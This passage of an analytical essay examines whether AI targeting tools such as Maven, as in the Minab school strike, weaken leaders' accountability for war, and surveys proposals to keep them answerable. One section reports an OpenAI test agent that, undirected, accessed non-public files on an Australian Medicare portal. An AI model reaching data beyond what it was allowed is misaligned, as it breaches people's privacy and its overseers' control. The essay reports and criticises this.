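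The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed this listing into the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform made by Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data. The school became a recommended target for the first day.

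Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Staff also had little time for checking, since the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

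After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, later cut several of them by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the error.

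AI therefore reportedly played a part in the strike, but the mistake about the building predated the use of Maven. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that press reports do not show software choosing the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. A slower process with more people might have found the 2019 remarks, or it might have failed, as the analysts in Kabul did after watching one car for most of a day.

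Maven may have affected the scale of the campaign more than anyone's sense of responsibility for it. A president can demand 1,000 strikes in a day only if his forces can prepare them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation cites analysts who thought that people alone could not have done the targeting fast enough to sustain the pace in Iran. In the threshold model, this speed would raise *q*, the leader's estimated chance of success, because a fast opening assault might paralyse the enemy before it could respond. The leader might then be more willing to start a war, even if he felt no less responsible for it.

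### Who answered for Minab

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. The administration still tried at first to blame Iranian forces, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, although analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. In July Trump told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

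In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the finding also covered a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission's report does not bind any court, but prosecutors could eventually use its evidence. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the war.

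Congress has pressed for the Pentagon's findings. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026) reported that in June senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the investigation. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October, and draft defence bills in both chambers contained language meant to force the report's release.

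Officials involved in the inquiry into the Iran school strike said that it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites Bloomberg as saying that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. It had apparently still not published the report by early December.

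If the advisers were protecting Hegseth or the president's party, they expected the report to do political damage even though it would describe overreliance on AI. This is indirect evidence against the idea that leaders expect AI to be blamed instead of them, since the sources were anonymous and the advisers may have had other motives. The advisers may also have feared the passages about staff cuts and haste more than those about software, because Hegseth had ordered the cuts himself.

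The officials who mentioned AI to Bloomberg faulted people for depending on it, and they also mentioned old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. No American leader has publicly blamed Maven for the strike. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. People familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for data quality. Some officers thus thought Maven was checking the intelligence, while Palantir thought this was the government's job. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment made a similar assumption about the other listeners on the intercom. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies.

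Nobody is publicly known to have lost their post over Minab. Hegseth was still defence secretary on 3 December, when Trump publicly defended him. Voters turned against the president's party in November, however. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes Democrats preparing to take control of both chambers of Congress with wide margins and pledging intense oversight of the Pentagon. How far Minab influenced those votes is unknown, and a war gives voters many other reasons to be angry.

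The Pentagon admitted its mistake in Kabul after 19 days, whereas nine months after Minab it had not published its findings. AI is one difference between the cases, but others could easily explain the delay. About fifteen times as many people died in Minab, it happened in a war that the government was still defending, and a different administration was in office.

### An agent on an Australian government portal

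Some of the clearest documentary evidence about who knew what comes from outside war. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally gained access to non-public files while researching medical spending. The files were on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

Nobody at OpenAI is reported to have ordered or approved the access. In the convoy strike, by contrast, the aircraft attacked the type of vehicle they had orders to attack. The OpenAI case is closer to Carro and Lagnado's hacking scenario in which the AI chose the method. Participants blamed the AI more than the person in that scenario, but the Australian government criticized the company.

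Much of that criticism was about what people did after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company notified the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September by emailing its public tip-off address, and agency staff first noticed the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

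Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the company sent its notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Public reports do not establish whether Altman knew of the breach at the time.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney with an apology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his statement that the models had acted "in ways they were not directed to", that this should not have happened, and that the company should have handled its response better. He did not offer the lack of direction as an excuse for the company.

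The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Altman declined to appear. Kwon was senior enough to speak for the company, so sending him was not the moral car washing that Filler fears. But Altman's absence spared him public questions about his own part, and the hearing drew less attention without him. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the inquiry's chair used the phrase "utterly unacceptable".

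On 10 November, after OpenAI's Medicare breach, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that his government would make AI companies report such incidents and would consider changing the criminal law (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). One of his ministers, Tony Burke, adapted an old excuse about guns, referring to people who "didn't know the computer was loaded" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). According to HeadTopics, which republishes other outlets' news, Albanese called the breach minor and OpenAI is not expected to face penalties.

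The company has so far faced embarrassment, a review of its agents' earlier activity, and the prospect of stricter law, but no executive is reported to have lost a job. The argument about leaders depends on what the next executive will expect. He or she would have reason to fear a public hearing after an AI agent's misconduct, and more reason to fear the consequences of keeping quiet about it.

### Why officials did not blame the machine

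In none of these cases has a national leader publicly blamed an AI system for a bad result.

| Case | Reported role of AI | Who approved the act | What officials said | Known personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, 2021 | None | Military officers | An honest mistake, after first defending the strike | No punishment |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Marked suspected militants, which the army denies | Intelligence officers, within limits set by commanders | Analysts verify each target | None made public for using Lavender |
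| Venezuela, 2026 | Unknown | The president | A victory | None |
| Minab, 2026 | Helped to prepare and recommend targets | Central Command, after the president ordered the assault | First that Iran was responsible, later that the inquiry was continuing | None made public |
| Australian portal, 2026 | Chose how to reach the files | Nobody, as far as is known | The company was sorry, and the access was not directed | A public apology by one executive |

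Blaming the software may be a poor strategy for a government. Officials who promise that people make the final decision, as Cooper and the Israeli army did, make it harder to claim later that the software decided. The public would also want to know who bought the software and who was supposed to check it. In the Minab case, those questions would lead to Hegseth, who had called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed" and had cut the teams that might have reviewed the site.

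Leaders also had easier ways to avoid blame that did not depend on AI. They could defend the act, attribute it to the enemy, or wait for an inquiry to finish. Milley defended the Kabul strike before anyone had established the facts, and the Trump administration at first attributed the Minab strike to Iranian forces. It is hard to tell in a single case whether AI made such tactics more effective. For example, an inquiry might take longer because the software is complicated, or because there were 1,000 targets in one day.

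This pattern counts against the strongest version of the second premise, that leaders routinely use machines as scapegoats. It is compatible with a weaker version, that a leader may expect less blame because software makes the chain of decisions harder for outsiders to follow. She would gain that advantage even if she never mentioned the software.

### What secrecy hides

Public statements are poor evidence of what leaders feel. A minister might tell colleagues privately that the system had recommended the strike, and feel less troubled as a result, while her spokesman insisted that people had decided everything. The officer who found it easier to act through Lavender spoke anonymously, and nobody has comparable testimony from a head of government. Leaders' silence about machines is therefore almost no evidence for or against the first premise, which is about how responsible they feel.

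Governments also control most of the evidence about blame. The Pentagon holds the Minab report, the Israeli army holds the records of how its officers used Lavender, and Claude's role in Venezuela remains unknown. Even in Australia, the government had not released the full review of the Medicare breach when it announced its response. The emails and messages became public in November because a senator had asked for them. Without that request, it would have been much harder to establish that nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach.

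The known cases are also an unusual sample. Reporters investigated Minab because so many children died there and fragments of an American missile remained. A mistaken strike on a few people in a remote area might leave no such trace, and governments have little reason to explain what their software did when an operation succeeds. If leaders blame machines mainly in small incidents or classified reviews, journalists would tend to miss it.

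The greatest difficulty is that most of these inquiries examine events after a leader has chosen to act, while the argument about leaders concerns the choice itself. To test that argument, historians would need minutes, drafts and private notes from before the confrontation that show how the president or prime minister weighed the risk and what part AI played. The Minab report, if the Pentagon publishes it, may explain how a school stayed on a list of military targets, but it is much less likely to reveal what Trump expected to answer for when he ordered the assault.

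## Rules meant to keep a leader answerable

Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners have proposed rules that would make it harder for people to escape the consequences of acting through AI. Many were thinking of soldiers and officers, so a rule could work as intended without holding a head of government accountable.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard want someone to accept responsibility before anyone switches on an unpredictable weapon. Nobody can foresee everything such a weapon will do, but its designers, developers and users can know that it will sometimes behave in ways they did not expect. If they go ahead anyway, they make what Taddeo and Blanchard call the moral gambit, agreeing to be morally responsible for the unexpected behavior too.

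Taddeo and Blanchard's gambit is a reply to Sparrow's complaint that it would be unfair to blame a commander for what an autonomous weapon chose to do. They argue that the blame is fair because the commander has agreed to the risk. Such an agreement means little if the commander did not understand it, so they want systems that people can interpret, decision-makers who know the systems' limits, and a justification for each use that weighs its risks and benefits. They also want regular ethics audits and a process for finding mistakes and compensating for them. Responsibility has to fall on individuals and not just on an organisation.

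They would allow the gambit only for non-lethal uses, so the prime minister could not have relied on it when she approved the strike on the convoy. But a non-lethal system can also start a confrontation, for example by disabling a neighbour's radar or patrol boat.

Whether the rule restrains a leader depends on who counts as the user. If the government lets an officer accept responsibility, the prime minister can blame that officer, and she may be better protected than she was without the rule. To restrain her, the rule would have to require her own signature on the decision to send the system into the dispute, which is the decision she controls. Signing might also make it harder for her to tell herself later that the machine decided, although none of the experiments on delegation tested this.

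Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind*, doubts that armed forces would penalize anyone for a gambit that failed. He imagines a senior military official, Jay, who accepts responsibility for a system that then does serious damage. Jay may feel terrible, and outsiders may blame him. But Chomanski argues that Jay should also face some legal, professional or reputational penalty unless there is an excellent reason to spare him. Otherwise, accepting responsibility does little to make him or the next official careful.

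Chomanski's main example is the Kabul strike, for which the Pentagon punished nobody. He also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan. It found that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders decide whether a case went to trial, even though an investigation might cast doubt on their own judgement. He doesn't expect much outside pressure either. In 2010 the Pentagon employed thousands of people to manage public opinion, while ten reporters covered it full-time. Accidents that killed nobody would attract even less attention. If he is right, officials would accept responsibility freely because they would never expect to face consequences.

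Chomanski's evidence is American and mostly about soldiers and their commanders. A prime minister has less to fear from military justice than they do, and more from voters and parliament. The scrutiny after Minab went further than Chomanski's figures suggest, though it did not get the report published.

### Proving who decided

Even a signed acceptance is of little use if nobody can establish what happened. Governments normally leave minutes and memoranda when they make decisions about war. Harry S. Truman's presidential library, for example, holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Machine-learning systems leave no comparable record of their reasoning that people can read. Sarah Logan, a researcher at the Australian National University, responds to this problem in Erskine and Miller's collection.

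Logan thinks that accountability does not require AI systems to explain their outputs, though many researchers want them to. She argues that international courts already judge people on incomplete records and on technology that the judges do not fully understand. She studied the tribunal that operated from 1993 to 2017 to try war crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia.

Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, stood trial over the 1995 massacre near Srebrenica, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed around 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Survivors described the executions, and shell casings, exhumed bodies and aerial photographs supported their accounts. The tribunal's judges valued the forensic evidence mainly because it agreed with evidence from other sources.

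They also let the parties contest the evidence. In another case, defence experts attacked both the methods used to identify victims from DNA and the credentials of the scientists who had done the work. The judges concluded that this had only strengthened the case for the DNA analysis.

Logan also discusses how tribunals judge authenticity. The United States supplied satellite images of disturbed earth at suspected mass graves, on condition that nobody discussed in court how it had made them. The tribunal admitted the images because it trusted their source. A later tribunal for Lebanon refused to admit documents from WikiLeaks, which it considered unverifiable.

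Investigators could examine the convoy strike in the same way without learning why the software ranked the convoy as urgent. They could compare the ranking with radar tracks and staff testimony, hear rival experts argue about training data that came only from cities, and check where the logs came from.

This approach can reach people at the top, since Krstić was a general. But physical evidence is more useful for establishing what happened than what a commander intended. In 2004 appeal judges reduced his conviction to aiding and abetting genocide, because the evidence did not prove that he shared the intent to commit it. The best evidence against the prime minister would probably be a memo warning her about the software and proof that she had read it, neither of which would be hidden by the algorithm's opacity.

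The lesson about authenticity is the hardest to apply to her. The government that supplied the satellite images was not on trial, but the logs of the convoy strike would come from her own defence ministry. If a court trusted the logs because of their source, it would let the accused choose the evidence. An independent body would need to hold copies from the start. A court would also have to be willing and able to hear the case, although a parliamentary inquiry could use the same methods.

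### What care a state owes

Ashley Deeks asks how careful a state must be to keep a machine from starting a war by mistake. In one of her scenarios, a country's armed underwater vehicles wrongly identify two foreign warships as attackers and sink them, though the ships were passing lawfully through the country's waters. In another, a hostile state corrupts the data used to train the vehicles, which then fire on a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers and on a third country's naval centre.

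International law gives little guidance on mistaken self-defense. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, but does not specify how sure it must be that an attack is under way. On a strict reading, any mistaken use of force is unlawful, no matter how careful the state was, while a more lenient reading excuses mistakes that were honest and reasonable. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of this kind, and several other governments seemed to agree.

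Deeks tentatively accepts the lenient reading, but she thinks a reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and review whether it could comply with the laws of war. Before deployment, it would also demand very high confidence in the system's performance, pay friendly hackers to attack it and pit it against a rival AI. If governments think these last checks go beyond what is reasonable, she wants them to adopt a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution". The state that made the mistake would have to prove it had been careful enough.

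What counts as reasonable also changes over time. In a third scenario, one country's underwater vehicles jam the sonar of another country's vehicles, which fire warning shots. The first country's vehicles then sink them. Deeks thinks that in 2015 this might have been considered an accident nobody could foresee. Now that more states use such vehicles, she would hold both governments at fault for failing to anticipate it.

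These duties fall on the state. If the prime minister's government broke them, the state might owe the neighbour compensation, which taxpayers would pay. In the threshold model, this raises *N*, the cost to her country, without changing her own guilt or blame. The higher cost would still deter a leader who cares about her country's losses.

A clear standard could even protect her. If the aircraft had passed every check, she could say the mistake was reasonable, and many people would accept that. But if her government had skipped the checks, her opponents could blame her for that specific failure. Deeks also hopes agreed rules would make the victims of a mistake react more predictably. The neighbour might then ask for test records and compensation before calling up its reserves.

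### Advice to governments

Deeks wrote as part of a research project, funded by the Australian defence department, at the Australian National University. Erskine, who led the project, urges governments in its 2025 recommendations to state explicitly that political and military leaders, and the relevant executive and legislative bodies, remain responsible for decisions to use force. She wants them to add that an AI system's advice neither shifts nor dilutes that responsibility. She also recommends teaching leaders that such advice is a guess based on data, and building reminders of the systems' limits into their design.

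These measures are meant to make a leader feel more responsible. A public declaration carries no penalty, but it makes blaming the software later more embarrassing. A head of government may never see the on-screen reminders, however. The prime minister received a proposal her staff had prepared, so someone would have had to copy the warning into it.

Mitja Sienknecht, another member of the project, argues that because a machine cannot be responsible, people must take on responsibility in its place, which she calls proxy responsibility. She proposes an oversight body of technical, legal and ethical experts to advise those who decide on war. The prime minister would have been more exposed if she had overruled such a body's written advice than if the body had not existed, but if it had approved the strike, she could have shared the responsibility with it. Its effect on her accountability therefore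 depends largely on whether it only advises her on the record or appears to authorise the decision.

The sociologist Jenny Davis would forbid governments to automate decisions to resort to force, and would put senior experts in war and intelligence at the centre of those decisions. The ban would rule out automated defences that could start a war while the leader is asleep. Someone would have to choose each confrontation at the time, so a leader would find it harder to treat the confrontation as the result of a setting approved months earlier.

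Deeks gives the most concrete advice about records. She wants senior leaders to give clear instructions on when the law allows an autonomous system to use force, and governments to be open about their reviews of AI errors, as they might be after civilian casualties. She also wants contracts that let the defence ministry see a system's training data and limitations. Such a contract might have reduced the confusion in Maven over who was checking the intelligence. Publishing the reviews is harder to guarantee, because they might embarrass some of the people who can release them.

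Osonde Osoba, a researcher who wrote one of the project's briefs, supports programmes to govern military AI but warns that slow ones could delay a state's decisions and weaken its ability to deter an attack. A rival might then be more tempted to strike first.

### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when necessary for a mission, provided they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

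The group cites research, some of it on drivers of automated cars, suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds and then levels off. Five seconds is therefore close to the minimum time a person would need to notice a mistake, and the group accepts that it does not guarantee real oversight. Operators would also need training, a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it.

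The Patriot accidents in Iraq show why a formal human role may not be enough. After the system shot down a British aircraft, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that firing would require an extra, deliberate step. An officer later ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, and the system automatically fired at an American aircraft. He either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

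The proposed minimum is also very short. One person could spend five seconds on each of 1,000 targets in less than an hour and a half. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds, four times as long, checking each target that the Lavender software recommended, though under the proposal approving such recommendations would count as a different situation from an autonomous attack.

The rule would constrain operators but have little effect on a leader. The prime minister could have spent an hour considering the proposal to strike the convoy, and probably needed a better question more than another five seconds. The exemption for defensive systems also covers some of the machines most likely to start a war without her decision. The waivers are more promising, because each one records that a commander wanted to forgo human judgement. If Congress required the president to approve waivers during a confrontation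 with another state, they could be traced to the person who chose the confrontation.

The same group wants developers to document a system's training data, tests and known failures before the Pentagon buys it. This would do more to expose a leader to blame. A certificate showing that the convoy software had been trained only on data from cities would have given the prime minister's staff a reason to stop the strike, and would have made ignorance a poor excuse if they let it go ahead.

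### What governments have accepted

Governments have agreed to much less than these proposals, and most of their commitments on military AI are not binding. After a summit in The Hague in 2023, 51 countries signed an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI that dealt largely with weapons. A second summit in Seoul in September 2024 produced the *Blueprint for Action*, which 61 states supported, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan.

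According to Erskine and Miller, the Blueprint comes closer than earlier agreements to addressing decisions about starting wars. The states supporting it recognised that AI could cause miscalculation and escalation and lower the threshold for conflict, and they cited the UN Charter as well as the laws on how wars are fought. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. None of these measures creates a penalty for a leader who goes to war on an AI system's advice.

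Erskine and Miller suggest several reasons why governments have neglected AI's role in decisions about war. Software that advises a cabinet seems harmless compared with a weapon, and much of it also has civilian uses. Cabinets discuss war in secret, and few governments want other states to regulate those discussions.

The pledges on nuclear weapons are the clearest. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control over decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control these decisions, and the Blueprint includes a similar principle. American policy also requires a human role in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

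Under these pledges, a person would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but the pledges do not settle how anyone would hold that person to account. Personal blame probably matters least in this case, because fear of a ruinous war already restrains leaders. Governments have promised much less about disputes with weak neighbours, where a moral buffer should have the most effect.

### When using AI brings extra blame

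Chomanski's other objection is that rules that succeed in making leaders answerable could also make them too cautious. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration argue that its officials are too cautious because people blame them for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a good one. Henry Miller, who worked there in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because of how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

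Chomanski fears that officials who had to accept responsibility for autonomous weapons would avoid risk as drug regulators do, even when the weapons could save lives. He accepts that soldiers may tolerate more risk than regulators, but points to what happened after the Srebrenica massacre, which took place near a UN peacekeeping base. The UN gave most of its missions permission to use force to protect civilians, but two lawyers found 20 years later that peacekeepers hardly ever did so, partly because they feared penalties for acting more than for failing to act. Chomanski does not claim that this fear was the main reason.

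A head of government who is cautious about using AI might decide against a strike. Critics of acting through AI want this restraint, but people can die as a result if a massacre is under way. She might instead order the same strike with human pilots, who could kill more civilians.

Suppose that pilots hit the wrong people in 4 per cent of strikes and autonomous aircraft in 2 per cent, and that a pilot's mistake would bring the prime minister 10 units of blame. Her expected blame is then 0.4 units per strike if she sends pilots. If a machine's mistake would bring her 15 units, her expected blame with the aircraft is 0.3, so she still has a reason to choose them. At 25 units it is 0.5, and she can expect less blame if she sends pilots, although they make twice as many mistakes. With these error rates, she has a reason to choose the more dangerous option only if a machine's mistake would bring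 her more than twice as much blame as a pilot's.

If the machine is no more accurate than a pilot, any extra blame for using it will push the leader towards pilots, but civilians will be no worse off. This fits Deeks's advice that states should hesitate to replace people with systems that are not more accurate. However, the error rates are hard to know, given Bo's doubts about separating human errors from the machine's.

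Extra blame for using AI also gives a leader a reason to hide it. Let *E* be the extra blame she would get after a failure if people knew she had used AI, *H* the further blame for having concealed it, and *c* the chance that they would find out. Admitting it costs her *E*, and hiding it costs her *c*(*E* + *H*) on average. She gains by hiding it if

*c* < *E* / (*E* + *H*)

If the penalty for using AI (*E*) and the added penalty for hiding it (*H*) are both 5, a leader gains from concealment only if the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. If *E* rises to 15 and *H* stays at 5, the leader gains whenever that chance is below 75 per cent. A government that raises the penalty for using AI therefore also has to raise the penalty for hiding it or make discovery more likely.

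The kind of liability also affects a leader's incentive to keep test results. Some writers favour strict liability, under which people answer for a harm however careful they were, but Scharf and Bazzy would rather have judges adapt existing doctrines. The prime minister has little reason to keep the results if she would be punished equally with or without careful tests, but she has a reason to keep them, at least when they are good, if careful testing can clear her.

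A simpler safeguard would be to require the same records and the same review after every mistaken strike, whether a pilot or a machine carried it out. An independent body would then routinely learn of AI's role, so the prime minister could gain little by keeping quiet about it. If she exaggerated the machine's part in the hope of being forgiven, the body could check her story against the records.
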